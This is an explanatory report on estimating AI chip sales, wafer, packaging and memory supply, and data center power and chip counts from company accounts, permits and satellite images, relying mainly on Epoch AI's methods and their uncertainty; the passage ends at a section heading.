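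The two results differ so much because newer TPUs provide far more computing power per dollar. At Epoch AI's median prices, $1 billion buys about 370,000 of the older v5e (74,000 H100e) or 244,000 of the v6e (226,000 H100e). Attributing revenue to the v6e instead of the v5e therefore reduces the estimated number of chips by a third but triples the estimated computing power.

### Broadcom's new customers

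TPU sales have grown a lot since then. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reported that Broadcom had $16.7 billion of AI revenue in the three months to August 2, 2026. Custom chips brought in 73% of that, or $12.2 billion, which is as much as Broadcom's AI revenue in all of fiscal 2024. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs that quarter, 65% more than in the quarter before, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026). At $12,000 each, those TPUs would account for $9.6 billion, or 79% of the custom-chip revenue, close to the 78% share that HSBC had forecast for Google in 2026.

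That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Broadcom no longer sells TPUs only to Google. Anthropic ordered $10 billion of Ironwood systems in 2025 and then another $11 billion, according to ASCII's *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025). Broadcom delivers these as complete server racks. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* puts the first order at about 400,000 chips, or $25,000 per chip, roughly double Epoch AI's price of $12,000 for the TPU alone. Dividing the $10 billion by $12,000 would give 833,000 chips, more than twice SemiAnalysis's figure. The size of this error in practice depends on how much of a rack Broadcom books as custom-chip revenue. Epoch AI has said it will adjust its TPU prices for outside buyers.

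Buyers can also be hard to identify. When Broadcom announced the first $10 billion order in September 2025 without naming the customer, Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth into 2026 and Beyond* attributed it to OpenAI. Anyone who believed this would have left the whole order out of a TPU count. SemiAnalysis says it told paying clients in early August that Google would start selling TPU systems to outside customers. OpenAI has since become a Broadcom customer, and Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeno, in the August 2026 quarter. To count TPUs, estimators now have to subtract OpenAI's purchases from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue but keep Anthropic's.

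CRN also reported that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers. If that includes the HBM inside TPUs, Epoch AI's price per TPU is too high, because it includes the HBM and Broadcom's margin on it. Its estimate of the number of TPUs is then too low. But the remark may only concern ordinary server memory.

Banks also publish TPU counts, which provide a rough check. In *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”*, an article on a supply-chain survey by the bank Mizuho, 龙 gave about 2.4 million TPUs for 2025 and a forecast of 4.3 million for 2026. The 2025 figure is close to Epoch AI's total of 2.35 million between January and early November, but the gap is much larger for 2026. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.3 million TPUs across Broadcom's second and third fiscal quarters, so the other two quarters would have to supply 3 million to reach 4.3 million. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to grow by only 30%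 in the fourth quarter. A second supplier, MediaTek, might account for some of the difference. The Mizuho survey is not a strong reason to doubt Epoch AI, though, because the survey's forecast for 2028 was five times that of Mizuho's own model.

### AMD

AMD reports a single revenue figure for data centers, which combines sales of its Instinct AI chips and its ordinary EPYC server processors. The company has said that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and that quarterly revenue from its main Instinct series first passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI uses these two statements to estimate Instinct revenue in the other quarters of 2024.

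Epoch AI has less information for 2025. In the second quarter, export controls blocked the chip AMD made for China, and demand for the new MI325X was weak. Epoch AI assumes that Instinct supplied 25–40% of that quarter's $3.24 billion in data center revenue, or $0.8–1.3 billion. It estimates that the MI325X sold for $10,000–20,000, with the low end for large buyers that got discounts.

If AMD had sold only MI325Xs that quarter, the count could be as low as 40,000 (the lowest revenue divided by the highest price) or as high as 130,000 (the highest revenue divided by the lowest price). But AMD sold several models, so Epoch AI also has to estimate the mix.

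### From input ranges to a 90% interval

The range of 40,000 to 130,000 exaggerates the uncertainty, because revenue and price are unlikely to both be at the extreme ends of their ranges. Epoch AI deals with this by using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the median estimate. Removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the results leaves the 90% interval.

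There is a shortcut for simple cases. Let r be the top of an input's 90% interval divided by the bottom. If the inputs are independent and their errors are log-normal, meaning that an estimate is as likely to be double the truth as half of it, then the same ratio for the result, R, follows from

(ln R)² = (ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + …

In the AMD example, r is about 1.6 for revenue and 2 for price, so R is about 2.3, which narrows the interval to roughly 47,000–110,000 chips. If AMD published its exact Instinct revenue, R would only fall to 2, so better information on prices, the wider input, would help more.

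Adding inputs widens the interval, so estimates for Google's TPU are less certain than those for Nvidia's GPUs. The interval is widest when a new model has just gone on sale. In the third quarter of 2025, Broadcom was already making the TPU v6e in volume, and the top of Epoch AI's interval for it was 1.6 times the bottom. The v7 was just starting production, and the top of its interval was 3.3 times the bottom because nobody outside the companies knew its share of production.

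A simulation only includes the uncertainty that someone puts into it. For example, if Epoch AI's figure for Broadcom's margin is too high in one quarter, it is probably too high in the others. A program that draws a new margin for each quarter lets these errors cancel out, so its interval for the year is too narrow. Drawing one margin for the whole year avoids this, but the programmer has to know which errors are correlated.

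The bigger danger is that the model itself is wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% because it had changed its view of how production works, although nothing in Broadcom's accounts had changed. Similarly, if a model divides revenue from racks by the price of a bare TPU, its chip count will be wrong however carefully the price range is chosen.

Epoch AI's median estimates add up to 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Adding the top of the interval for every quarter and version gives 2.97 million, slightly less than the roughly 3 million that Nvidia disclosed. A true number that high would be very unlikely if the intervals were right, so they seem too narrow. Epoch AI's possible explanations for the low estimate include assuming too high a price and assigning too little revenue to Blackwell.

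### Which chips are easiest to count this way?

Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates, which have the narrowest intervals. The table gives its January 2026 estimates for some of the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025.

| Chip | Estimated number sold | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 461,000–638,000 | 1.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 | 1.6 |
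| AMD MI350X | 36,000 | 27,000–47,000 | 1.7 |
| AMD MI300X | 46,000 | 28,000–67,000 | 2.4 |
| Google TPU v7 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 | 3.3 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,000 | 8,000–36,000 | 4.4 |

Nvidia's chip sales are the easiest to estimate because the company publishes its AI revenue and comments on the mix, so mainly the price has to be estimated. TPUs are the next easiest, followed by AMD's chips, because Broadcom tells investors what share of its AI revenue comes from custom chips, while AMD only occasionally gives the equivalent figure for Instinct. TPUs may have become harder to count since these estimates were made, because Broadcom now has more customers and sells whole racks.

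An error in the AMD estimate would have little effect on the world total. AMD's sales that quarter came to about 200,000 H100e, compared with 2.4 million for Nvidia and 800,000 for TPUs. If the AMD estimate were wrong by half, the total for all three would change by 3%, while an error of the same proportion for TPUs would change it by 12%.

Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to count than any of these, because Amazon rents them out through its cloud business instead of selling them and does not publish a quarterly breakdown of Trainium revenue. Epoch AI therefore relies on a chip count that Amazon disclosed in February 2026. Its estimate before that was about 1.8 times too high. Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips for their own use, and their accounts contain no chip sales either. Among the Chinese designers, Cambricon publishes the number of chips it sells, so its sales are easier to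 count than Nvidia's. For Huawei, Epoch AI has to combine estimates from outside analysts.

For some smaller sellers, the accounts at least give an upper limit on the number of chips sold. Intel missed its target of $500 million in sales of its Gaudi AI chips in 2024. It planned to sell 200,000–250,000 of them in 2025 for about $3 billion, or $12,000–15,000 each. At those prices, it sold at most about 42,000 in 2024. Epoch AI thinks all the chip families it leaves out, including Intel's, probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

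## How well can outsiders estimate what the chip factories produce?

The method for estimating chip counts from Nvidia's revenue also works one step earlier in the supply chain, for estimating wafer counts from TSMC's revenue. It suits TSMC well because the company reports each quarter how its wafer revenue divides between process nodes. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 3 nm wafers brought in 28% of that revenue, 5 nm wafers 35% and 7 nm wafers 14%, according to TSMC (2026).

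TSMC's management report also lists wafer shipments of 3.96 million for that quarter and 15 million for the year. But these totals cover every process from the newest to those that are decades old, and the company does not split them by node or customer. It does split revenue by broad product type. High-performance computing supplied 55%, but that category includes ordinary server processors and networking chips as well as AI chips. TSMC does not publish its yields or packaging capacity.

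### Counting 3 nm wafers

The 28% is a share of wafer revenue, which is smaller than TSMC's total revenue of $33.73 billion because the total also includes work such as packaging. Epoch AI puts 3 nm wafer revenue for the quarter at $8.01 billion and assumes a price of $20,000 per wafer, so

3 nm wafers = $8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 ≈ 400,000.

Someone who took 28% of total revenue by mistake would get $9.4 billion and about 18% too many wafers.

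The price per wafer is again the uncertain input. Epoch AI's range of $17,000–22,000 gives 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. The same calculation for the 5 nm family, which includes the process Nvidia uses for Blackwell, gives 576,000 wafers at $17,500 each. To estimate world output, Epoch AI divides TSMC's output by its share of leading-edge capacity, which Epoch AI assumes is about 90%.

TSMC's published total does little to help check these numbers. Together, the two estimates imply that about 25% of the wafers shipped that quarter brought in 63% of wafer revenue. That is plausible, since wafers made with new processes cost far more than those made with old ones, but a 3 nm count of 350,000 or 450,000 would be just as plausible.

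Some 3 nm figures from SemiAnalysis, a paid tracker, are public, which allows a direct comparison with Epoch AI's estimates. The last column of the table gives the average wafer price at which Epoch AI's method would produce the SemiAnalysis number.

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI higher by | Price that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
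| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's total for the year is 8% higher than SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI suspects that the difference comes from its use of a fixed price per wafer, because the real average price changes with the mix of customers and 3 nm variants. Price could explain the whole difference, but only if the average in the first and third quarters was above the top of Epoch AI's own range. The fixed price also makes Epoch AI's wafer count grow exactly as fast as revenue. Epoch AI estimates that 3 nm output grew 64% from the first quarter to the fourth, while SemiAnalysis estimates 79%.

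A gap of 4–13% is small for someone deciding whether to pay for 3 nm totals, but it does not show that either firm is right. SemiAnalysis draws on more than revenue, but it uses the same TSMC accounts, and both firms may have heard the same things about wafer prices. Suppose TSMC gave its largest customers discounts that neither firm knew about, and the true average wafer price in the fourth quarter was $18,000. TSMC would then have shipped 445,000 wafers, and both estimates would be too low while still agreeing to within 4%. A wafer count from TSMC would reveal the error.

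Assuming a fixed price per wafer is getting riskier. 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, reported that TSMC had $46.72 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with 3 nm at 33% of wafer revenue. The 2 nm process was at 8%, up from 3% a quarter earlier (TSMC, 2026). If wafers still supply about 85% of total revenue, 3 nm brought in roughly $13 billion. At $20,000 per wafer, that would be about 655,000 wafers, 64% more than in the last quarter of 2025.

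Such fast growth is hard to reconcile with *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article that reported that TSMC lacked the cleanroom space to add enough 3 nm capacity. TSMC can still make some extra wafers. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it was converting 5 nm capacity to 3 nm. But some of the apparent growth probably comes from higher prices.

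### Packaging

Outsiders have no revenue figure from which to estimate CoWoS output. Epoch AI starts from industry analysts' estimates of monthly capacity, which are 35,000–40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and assumes steady growth between them. In its central case, monthly capacity rises by 2,250 wafers each month, from about 39,000 to 66,000. Adding up the twelve months of 2025 gives about 640,000 wafers.

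Nobody outside TSMC knows whether capacity really rose smoothly. If it had stayed at 39,000 wafers a month until the end of June and then jumped to 66,000, the annual total would hardly change, at 630,000, but the second-quarter total would fall from 151,000 wafers to 117,000. That is less than the roughly 125,000 wafers that Epoch AI estimates the leading AI chip designers used in that quarter. The annual figures are therefore much safer to use than the quarterly ones.

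TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging limits how far off the annual figure can be. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said on the same call that advanced packaging had brought in slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025, or a little more than $12 billion. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC charges $12,000 per wafer for the older form of CoWoS and $17,000 for the form that Blackwell needs. At those prices, 640,000 wafers would bring in $7.7–10.9 billion, which leaves room in the total for other kinds of packaging. A million wafers would fit only if nearly all of them were the cheaper kind. The limit is loose, though, because 700,000 wafers would fit easily and unused capacity brings in no revenue.

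TSMC's capacity is also slightly less than the world's supply. Chiam and colleagues note that other packaging companies, such as ASE and Amkor, do some CoWoS work, and that Google and Amazon have begun to use a rival process from Intel.

### Memory

None of the three HBM makers consistently reports its HBM revenue. The annual market size is fairly solid, because Micron has put it at $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. To get quarterly figures, Epoch AI uses

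HBM market = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ that supplier's share of the market.

Outsiders have to infer SK Hynix's revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from remarks such as one that HBM made up 40% of its DRAM (main memory) revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Micron is sometimes more direct, and reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for the quarter that ended in August 2025. That implies a total HBM market of about $10 billion for the quarter if Micron's share was 20%, or $11 billion if it was 18%. The shares come from Counterpoint Research, and Epoch AI warns that they may be inaccurate.

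These figures are in dollars, which can move very differently from the number of memory chips. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May ‘26 Edition* (2026), a monthly tracker for subscribers, reported that memory exports from China, South Korea and Taiwan reached a record value in April 2026, while their weight had barely changed in a year. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from higher prices. Much of the tracker consists of public trade statistics and monthly company revenue, including a series for Korean HBM exports, which rose 187% over the same year. Non-subscribers could use that series to check the quarterly pattern of HBM sales without relying on market shares, though it is also in dollars.

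### From chips back to wafers

Supply estimates can help check the chip sales estimates in the previous section. If Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon appear to have sold more chips than the fabs, packaging lines and memory makers could support, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

Epoch AI's formula for the wafers behind a given number of chips is

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield).

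If a GPU needs two dies, and a wafer has room for 60 dies of which 70% work, each wafer supplies enough for 21 GPUs. If 5% of packages then fail and their dies and memory are lost, about 20 GPUs are left per wafer, so an order for 500,000 GPUs uses about 25,000 wafers. At a die yield of 50% it would use 35,000, and at 85% it would use 21,000. Epoch AI considers die yields from 50% to 85% typical of advanced nodes.

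Outsiders can estimate the number of packaging wafers from how many packages fit on each wafer. At 288 gigabytes per GPU and $12 per gigabyte, the same 500,000 GPUs need about $1.8 billion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), allowing for failed packages.

What a wafer estimate includes also matters. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 437,000 smartphone wafers planned at 3 nm for 2026 to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. That is only six or seven GPUs per wafer, which looks low because a wafer yields dozens of AI dies. The estimate may also count wafers for the processors and network switches in a Rubin rack, which TSMC also makes at 3 nm.

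Next, Epoch AI moves the demand back in time. It assumes that the fab finishes a wafer ten weeks before the chip is sold. A quarter has 13 weeks, so Epoch AI assigns ten thirteenths of the logic wafers to the quarter before the sale. For packaging and memory, it moves two thirds. The evidence for these delays is weak, and Epoch AI gives different figures for logic elsewhere, with 12 weeks in its *FAQ* and 16 in a separate analysis. With a 16-week delay, the chips sold in 2025 come from a period when the world made about 3.4 million leading-edge wafers, compared with 3.8 million in calendar 2025. That alone would raise a 10% share of supply to about 11%.

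Finally, some chips have used up components but do not appear in sales figures. Nvidia's stock of parts and unfinished chips is the largest item, and Epoch AI has to guess its contents. It attributes 70–80% of the inventory to AI GPUs and assumes that 70% of the unfinished chips have reached packaging. It then divides the resulting dollar value by the production cost per chip. One case supports this last step. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, a chip for the Chinese market, after the US restricted exports in April 2025. Dividing that amount by Epoch AI's cost estimate gives 600,000–700,000 chips, the same range others had reported.

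Partners hold Google's and Amazon's unfinished chips, so outsiders cannot see either company's inventory. Epoch AI instead projects how many chips the two companies would make in early 2026, since much of the material for those chips was used in late 2025. For Amazon, it extended a rising trend from 335,000 Trainium chips to 390,000, give or take 30%.

### Do the chips fit?

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, 90% of the HBM market by value, and 10% of leading-edge logic wafers. Its simulation gives about a 5% chance that their demand for HBM exceeded the estimated supply, and almost no chance that their demand for CoWoS did.

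This test is strict for packaging and memory but very weak for logic wafers. If the supply figures are right, the four companies had enough packaging to make at most 15% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, and enough memory to make at most 11% more. They had enough logic wafers to make ten times as many. The test also catches only chip counts that are too high. If Epoch AI had missed a fifth of Nvidia's GPUs, more of the supply would have no known user, which would look like idle capacity or other customers' orders.

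The chip estimates may be too low. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers' estimated share of CoWoS was 98–99%, which fits the severe shortage at the time. From the second quarter of 2025 it was only 83–86%, even though TSMC's chief executive had described CoWoS as sold out through 2025. Untracked designers may have used the rest, or capacity may have arrived later than the straight-line estimate assumes. Uncounted Nvidia GPUs could also explain the gap, since Epoch AI's central estimate of Blackwell sales was below Nvidia's own figure.

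TSMC's accounts also suggest that Epoch AI's estimate may be too low. On its January 2026 call, TSMC said that AI accelerators had supplied a "high-teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue, or roughly $21–23 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' logic wafers cost $7.0 billion and their CoWoS packaging $8.3 billion, a total of $15.3 billion. Chips from other designers should explain some of the gap, but Epoch AI estimates that these are a small part of the market. TSMC may also define accelerators more broadly than Epoch AI does. If the packaging estimate is about right, spending on logic would have to be nearly twice the estimate to close the gap, through higher prices, lower yields or more chips. This comparison should count for more than agreement with analysts because TSMC knows its actual revenue.

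Analysts at the bank JP Morgan and two research firms, TrendForce and Global Semi Research, mostly agree with Epoch AI. The table compares their estimates with Epoch AI's.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) |
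| Broadcom's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 (Google only) | 96,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Broadcom's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 51,000 (Google only) | 70,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Nvidia's share of HBM, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| AMD's share of HBM, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) |

The Broadcom figures differ most, possibly because JP Morgan includes chips that Broadcom makes for other customers, such as Meta. Epoch AI's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares of CoWoS also match those from the industry site SemiWiki, but this is weaker evidence because SemiWiki supplied most of the year-end capacity figures in the model.

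The HBM that the model could not assign to anyone provides better evidence. It made up about 36% of supply, or $2.65 billion, in the last quarter of 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped around 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies that December, before US export controls took effect. Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3–1.7 billion, more than half of the unassigned amount. The unassigned share had been nearly as high all year, so its level in that quarter is weak evidence. But it fell to 15% in the next quarter, when the controls were in force, as would be expected if Chinese buyers had been taking much of the unassigned HBM.

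Officials can now use this kind of accounting when they license chip exports. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* says that US licensing policy for H200 exports requires evidence that sales to China will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took 97% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2025, so spare memory would have been hard to demonstrate. That figure depends heavily on how Epoch AI dates Nvidia's year-end inventory, so its full-year estimate of 90% is safer to use.

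The logic check should become more useful as AI chips move to 3 nm. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting the processors and network chips that accompany the accelerators. At those shares, an estimate that overcounts Nvidia's or Google's chips could exceed what TSMC can make. However, those percentages come from SemiAnalysis' paid models, and TSMC's reports still do not show which customers get the wafers.

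## How can a data center's power and chip count be read from images and permits?

Revenue and wafer counts give totals for whole companies, but they don't show how much computing power is at a particular site. Outside observers can't see the chips in a data center, so analysts usually estimate the site's power first and then work out how many chips it could run.

The method works because nearly all the electricity that computing equipment uses turns into heat. A hall with 100 megawatts of IT power needs cooling equipment that can remove at least 100 megawatts of heat, and most of that equipment has to be outdoors.

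### What to look for in an image

Epoch AI recognizes AI data centers by their cooling units, backup generators and substations. The cooling units are boxes with fans on top and sit beside the building or on its roof. The generators are boxes without fans, in rows along the walls. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a gray slab covered with metal frames and cables, though in China and the Gulf it may be inside a building. Warehouses can be just as large, but they have trucks and loading areas along their edges instead, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

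Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with ten-meter pixels, can show when builders clear the land and put up the walls. To count fans, analysts need commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less. The number and size of the fans also help identify the type of cooling. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a few fans that can be more than five meters across, while an air-cooled chiller has many small ones. Each chiller at Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas, has 24 fans.

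A substation's size gives another clue to a data center's power. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the local utility had announced that one substation would supply 150 MW, and FAS inferred a similar figure for another of about the same size. The utility later put the two at 142 MW and 150 MW. FAS could make this estimate only because the utility had published a figure for the first substation.

### From fans to megawatts

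Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. It found the relationship between these features and capacity in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling system also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting, and the cooling overhead allows for this. Peak PUE tends to be slightly higher than the yearly average that companies publish, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better evidence.

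Epoch AI's main example is a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. It describes a building with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and reports that the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. It checks this against a permit document that lists the towers' maximum water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, every 3 gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the capacity is

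144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW,

which is within 1% of the model's result.

However, the permit's figure covers two buildings. *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), from Nebraska's environment department (NDEE), lists 14 towers with two fan cells each and a flow of 5,160 gallons per minute per cell. Seven towers can therefore remove only about 106 MW. Most likely, the modeled 210.5 MW also covers both buildings and Epoch AI's description of it is wrong. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at 79 MW, which is plausible with 106 MW of cooling but not with 210 MW. If the model did give 210.5 MW for seven towers, it was too high by a factor of two and matched the permit by coincidence.

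At a peak PUE of 1.2, a building with 79 MW of IT power has 95 MW of facility power. The towers could remove more than 95 MW of heat, perhaps because Google installed a spare tower in each building. Six towers would remove 91 MW. Cleanview puts the site's third building at 87 MW, between Epoch AI's IT and facility figures for a building of this design.

### Generators and permits

Data centers usually need air-quality permits because their diesel backup generators pollute. Operators normally install enough backup to run the whole facility at peak demand even if one generator fails, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). At a site that follows this practice, the generators' total capacity should be slightly above the facility power.

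The Omaha fact sheet can be used to test this because it gives the fuel consumption of each of the 81 main generators. At full load, they burn fuel with a total heat energy of about 590 MW. Large diesel generators turn roughly 35–40% of that into electricity, so the site has 207–236 MW of backup power. Epoch AI's estimate for the two buildings implies 190 MW of facility power, which is less than the generators can supply, so the fact sheet supports the estimate.

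This check is becoming less reliable for the largest AI data centers. Epoch AI warns that their backup capacity is sometimes far below their peak power, probably because some operators would rather let part of the computing stop during a power cut than pay for more generators. At those sites, generator capacity gives only a lower limit on peak power.

The type of permit also matters. Omaha's 2023 construction permit allowed 176 main generators, more than twice the 81 that the draft operating permit listed as installed in 2025. Treating the construction permit as a list of existing equipment would have overstated the site's power by a factor of about two. Construction permits are more useful for forecasting. In July 2026 the state proposed to allow 76 more main generators and 24 more cooling towers, according to the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions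 LLC*. Epoch AI's latest images then still showed empty land where Epoch AI expected the fourth and fifth buildings.

The permits are for Westwood Solutions LLC, and none of these documents lists Google as the applicant. Gonzalez (2023), in *Google Seeks To Stretch Farther In Northwest Omaha*, reported from city documents that the company represents Google.

Companies sometimes build more than their permits allow. FAS reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. xAI later removed the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

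### What companies and grid operators disclose

The most useful company statements give a number for a specific building. In September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips at Stargate Abilene, told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that this is exactly 103 MW per building, which matches the IT power that the developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier.

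Statements about progress are less reliable. In April 2025 the developer Khazna said the steel structure of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, was complete. FAS found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from earlier that month. The steel still looked incomplete in August.

Grid plans can reveal a large project early, but the power often arrives later than planned. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, planned for 1,480 MW of new Microsoft demand in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site there had only 369 MW of IT power by July 2026 and expects it to reach 737 MW in early 2027.

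### From megawatts to chips

Once the IT power is known, the number of chips follows from

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead).

Chip power is the rated power draw of one AI chip. The server overhead covers the other parts of the server, such as its ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it to 1.14. For Nvidia's GB200 racks, the product of the two overheads is about 1.74.

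Suppose a hall has 100 MW of IT power and contains GB200s, whose GPUs are rated at 1,200 watts each. Each GPU needs 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 watts of IT power, so the hall can power about 48,000 of them. Each is worth about 2.5 H100e, for a total of about 121,000 H100e. Crusoe gives similar figures for Abilene, with up to 50,000 GPUs in each 103 MW building.

The estimated chip count depends on which chip the hall contains. The table shows how many chips 100 MW would support at the ratios Epoch AI uses for four sites. The H100 figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and those for the B300 and TPU v7 come from Meta's Aiken site and Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, respectively, in its *AI data centers updates*.

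| Chip | Site | IT power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100e in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Colossus 1 | 1.39 kW | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | Meta Aiken | 2.21 kW | 45,000 | 114,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | Stargate Abilene | 2.04 kW | 49,000 | 123,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | Lake Mariner | 1.67 kW | 60,000 | 140,000 |

Mistaking B300s for TPU v7s would make the estimate of computing power about 23% too high, and mistaking H100s for TPU v7s would nearly double the estimate. At least among these four chips, generation affects the estimate more than brand does, so an estimator who knows when a hall opened can rule out the worst mistakes.

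Epoch AI gives each of the first three buildings at the Omaha site 79 MW. But it estimates 40,000 H100 equivalents for the one that opened in April 2024 and 111,000 for the one that opened around June 2026, because it assumes the later building has newer TPUs.

Owners usually don't disclose which chips a building contains, so Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of what the owner had bought by the time the building opened. It assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, this gives a mix of TPU v6e and v7. New evidence about an owner's chips can greatly change the estimate of a site's computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI revised the chip mix at Huawei's Wuhu data center in China, which lowered the site's estimated computing power from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its estimated power use only fell from 199 to 197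 MW.

A disclosed chip count can still be misread. Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a module with two B200 GPUs, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 or 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that it usually means 50,000. Nvidia's specifications also tend to give a peak speed that the chip reaches only when it can skip many of the calculations. That speed is twice what the chip can reach in most uses, so an estimator who used it for a new chip but not for the H100 would get twice the correct number of H100e.

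### How accurate are the power estimates?

Epoch AI compared the cooling model with other evidence about the same sites, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of these values. In two cases, presumably including Omaha, Epoch AI knew the actual cooling capacity, and it describes its estimates for those as near-perfect.

These results probably overstate the model's accuracy. The largest errors were bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, and a model usually does worse on sites that weren't used to tune it. Some of the reference values are also estimates.

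A separate analysis by Epoch AI gives a more cautious figure, an 80% chance that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW. Errors could be even larger, because the specifications show that the same cooling unit's capacity can be half or double the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. FAS points out that images cannot show fan speed.

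The factor of 1.4 applies only to power. An estimate of H100e also includes the uncertainty about the chips, so its range should be wider unless the owner has disclosed what it installed.

Combining several sources reduces the risk of a large error. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. Dividing this by Crusoe's 103 MW of IT power gives a peak PUE of 1.43, close to Epoch AI's usual assumption.

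Estimates for a site can differ partly because sources define capacity differently. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that companies and the press have reported the Stargate sites' capacities inconsistently. For each Abilene building, Oracle's total implies 103 MW and Epoch AI's facility figure is 147 MW, which are compatible because they measure different things. *Vulcan Weekly Research*, from the energy data firm SynMax, lists 120 MW per building, and it is unclear which of the other two figures this should match.

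A September 2025 image of xAI's Colossus 2 data center showed 121 chillers, which Epoch AI estimated could support 200 MW. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later disclosed about 210 MW of "compute power" for the first group of chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean the power of the GPU servers alone and adds the power of the other computing equipment to get 239 MW of IT power. If that is right, the chiller estimate was 16% too low.

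Rough estimates like these are good enough to check a large claim. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling at the site. Even if the true figure were twice that, it would be well short of a gigawatt.

### When the cooling misleads

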